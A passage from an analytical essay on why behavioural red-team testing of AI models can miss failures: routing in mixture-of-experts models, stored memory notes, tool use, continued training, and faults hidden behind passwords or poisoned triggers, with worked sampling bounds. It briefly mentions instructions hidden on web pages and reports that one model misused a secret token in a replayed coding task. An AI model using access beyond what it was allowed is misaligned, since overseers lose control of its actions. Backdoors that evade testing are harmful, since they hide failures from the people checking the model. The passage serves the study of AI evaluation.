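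Wang and colleagues conclude that existing certificates are unreliable for these models because routing replaces one fixed function with several. But a router and its experts still form a single function if the same prompt always leads to the same output, and the argument for smoothing applies to any function. Routing alone should therefore not invalidate a certificate for the majority vote. If the attacks changed the output of the underlying model rather than the vote, they did not contradict the certificates. They would instead show that a certificate offers little protection to someone who uses the model without the vote.

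An exception would be a service that processes several users' prompts together and limits how many tokens each expert can accept. One user's answer could then depend on other people's prompts, and testing prompts one at a time would miss this.

Testers also can't assume that a few experts handle all the harmful requests. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a model in which a few "safety experts" seemed to do so, but the pattern largely disappeared when the researchers counted every expert selected for a token.

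### Memory, tools and later training

An assistant with persistent memory saves notes from one conversation and reads them in later ones, so its input is the prompt and the notes. Ten thousand tests that all start with an empty memory cover many prompts but only one memory state. If 20 notes can each be present or absent, there are more than a million possible states.

A tester can simulate long histories, but this reduces the number of independent trials. For example, 200 simulated users with 50 conversations each make 10,000 conversations. If failures depend mainly on the notes that each user has accumulated, there are only about 200 independent trials. The 95% bound on the share of users affected is then 1.5%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would give.

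Stored notes can act as the internal switch in Srivastava's theorems, which prove limits on what a tester can learn from answers alone. Srivastava also calculates how many samples of real use a tester needs when they can look inside the model. If a probe detects whether the switch is on with 90% accuracy in both states, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the failure rate in deployment to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With 60% accuracy, it takes nearly a million. Notes stored as readable text should be easier to inspect than a switch hidden in the weights, but a tester must still work out which notes cause failures.

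Tool use weakens the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. A model that browses websites or runs programs receives their output as new input, so its own actions affect what it sees next. It therefore makes sense to test whole tasks rather than single steps. If 10,000 steps produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 per step, but a task of 100 steps that each fail at that rate would fail about 3% of the time. Tools also allow other people to supply part of the input, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. The tools in a test may also offer different opportunities from the real ones, such as the secret token that GPT-6 Astra misused in a replayed coding task.

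If a model keeps learning after deployment, the earlier tests were run on a version that no longer exists. Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with all 500 coefficients in the range where it had no failures, then continued training it. Its average loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, fell, but its loss on the worst inputs rose rapidly. After 1,000 training steps, an adversarial search could find failures.

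Larger systems have changed in similar ways. After further training, KataGo again lost games to an attack it had learned to beat. Clarke and colleagues created a trigger just by adding harmless-looking data.

Developers can repeat the tests after each update, but this takes many more tests. To be 95% confident that a bound of 3 in 10,000 holds for all 52 weekly versions, they would need about 23,000 clean tests of each version, instead of the 10,000 needed for a single version. If the model learns separately from each user, there are as many versions as users, and testing them all is impractical.

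### Whether behavioural testing is independent of architecture

A red-teamer can test a transformer, a mixture of experts or a lookup table with the same prompts and scoring, but what a clean result means depends on the architecture. After training on 50 million points, Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network had no failures, while their ReLU network had failures close to typical points. Both would pass a random test of 20 million points, so the results alone would not show which network had failures.

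The best reply is that sampling bounds hold for any architecture. After 10,000 random inputs with no failures, the rule of three gives the same bound for a lookup table as for a trillion-parameter model. The bound even holds for the program with the secret value, whose true failure rate is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Randomised smoothing is similarly general. Cohen and colleagues consider it crucial that their theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, because it is unclear which smoothness assumptions deep networks satisfy.

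This reply is correct for a tester who wants to know only the failure rate and who samples independently from a fixed system. Architecture affects whether those conditions hold, because memory can link one test to the next and further training changes the system. It also affects whether a tester can conclude that failures are absent or hard for an adversary to find.

Uncertainty about the architecture can limit what more testing can achieve. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to have a fault, and that a fault is equally likely to fill a region the search would certainly find or to depend on a password it would never find. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from one half to one third. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would leave it at one third, because the only fault still possible is one that depends on a password. To lower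 it further, the tester would need another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the weights or a record of how the developer trained the model.
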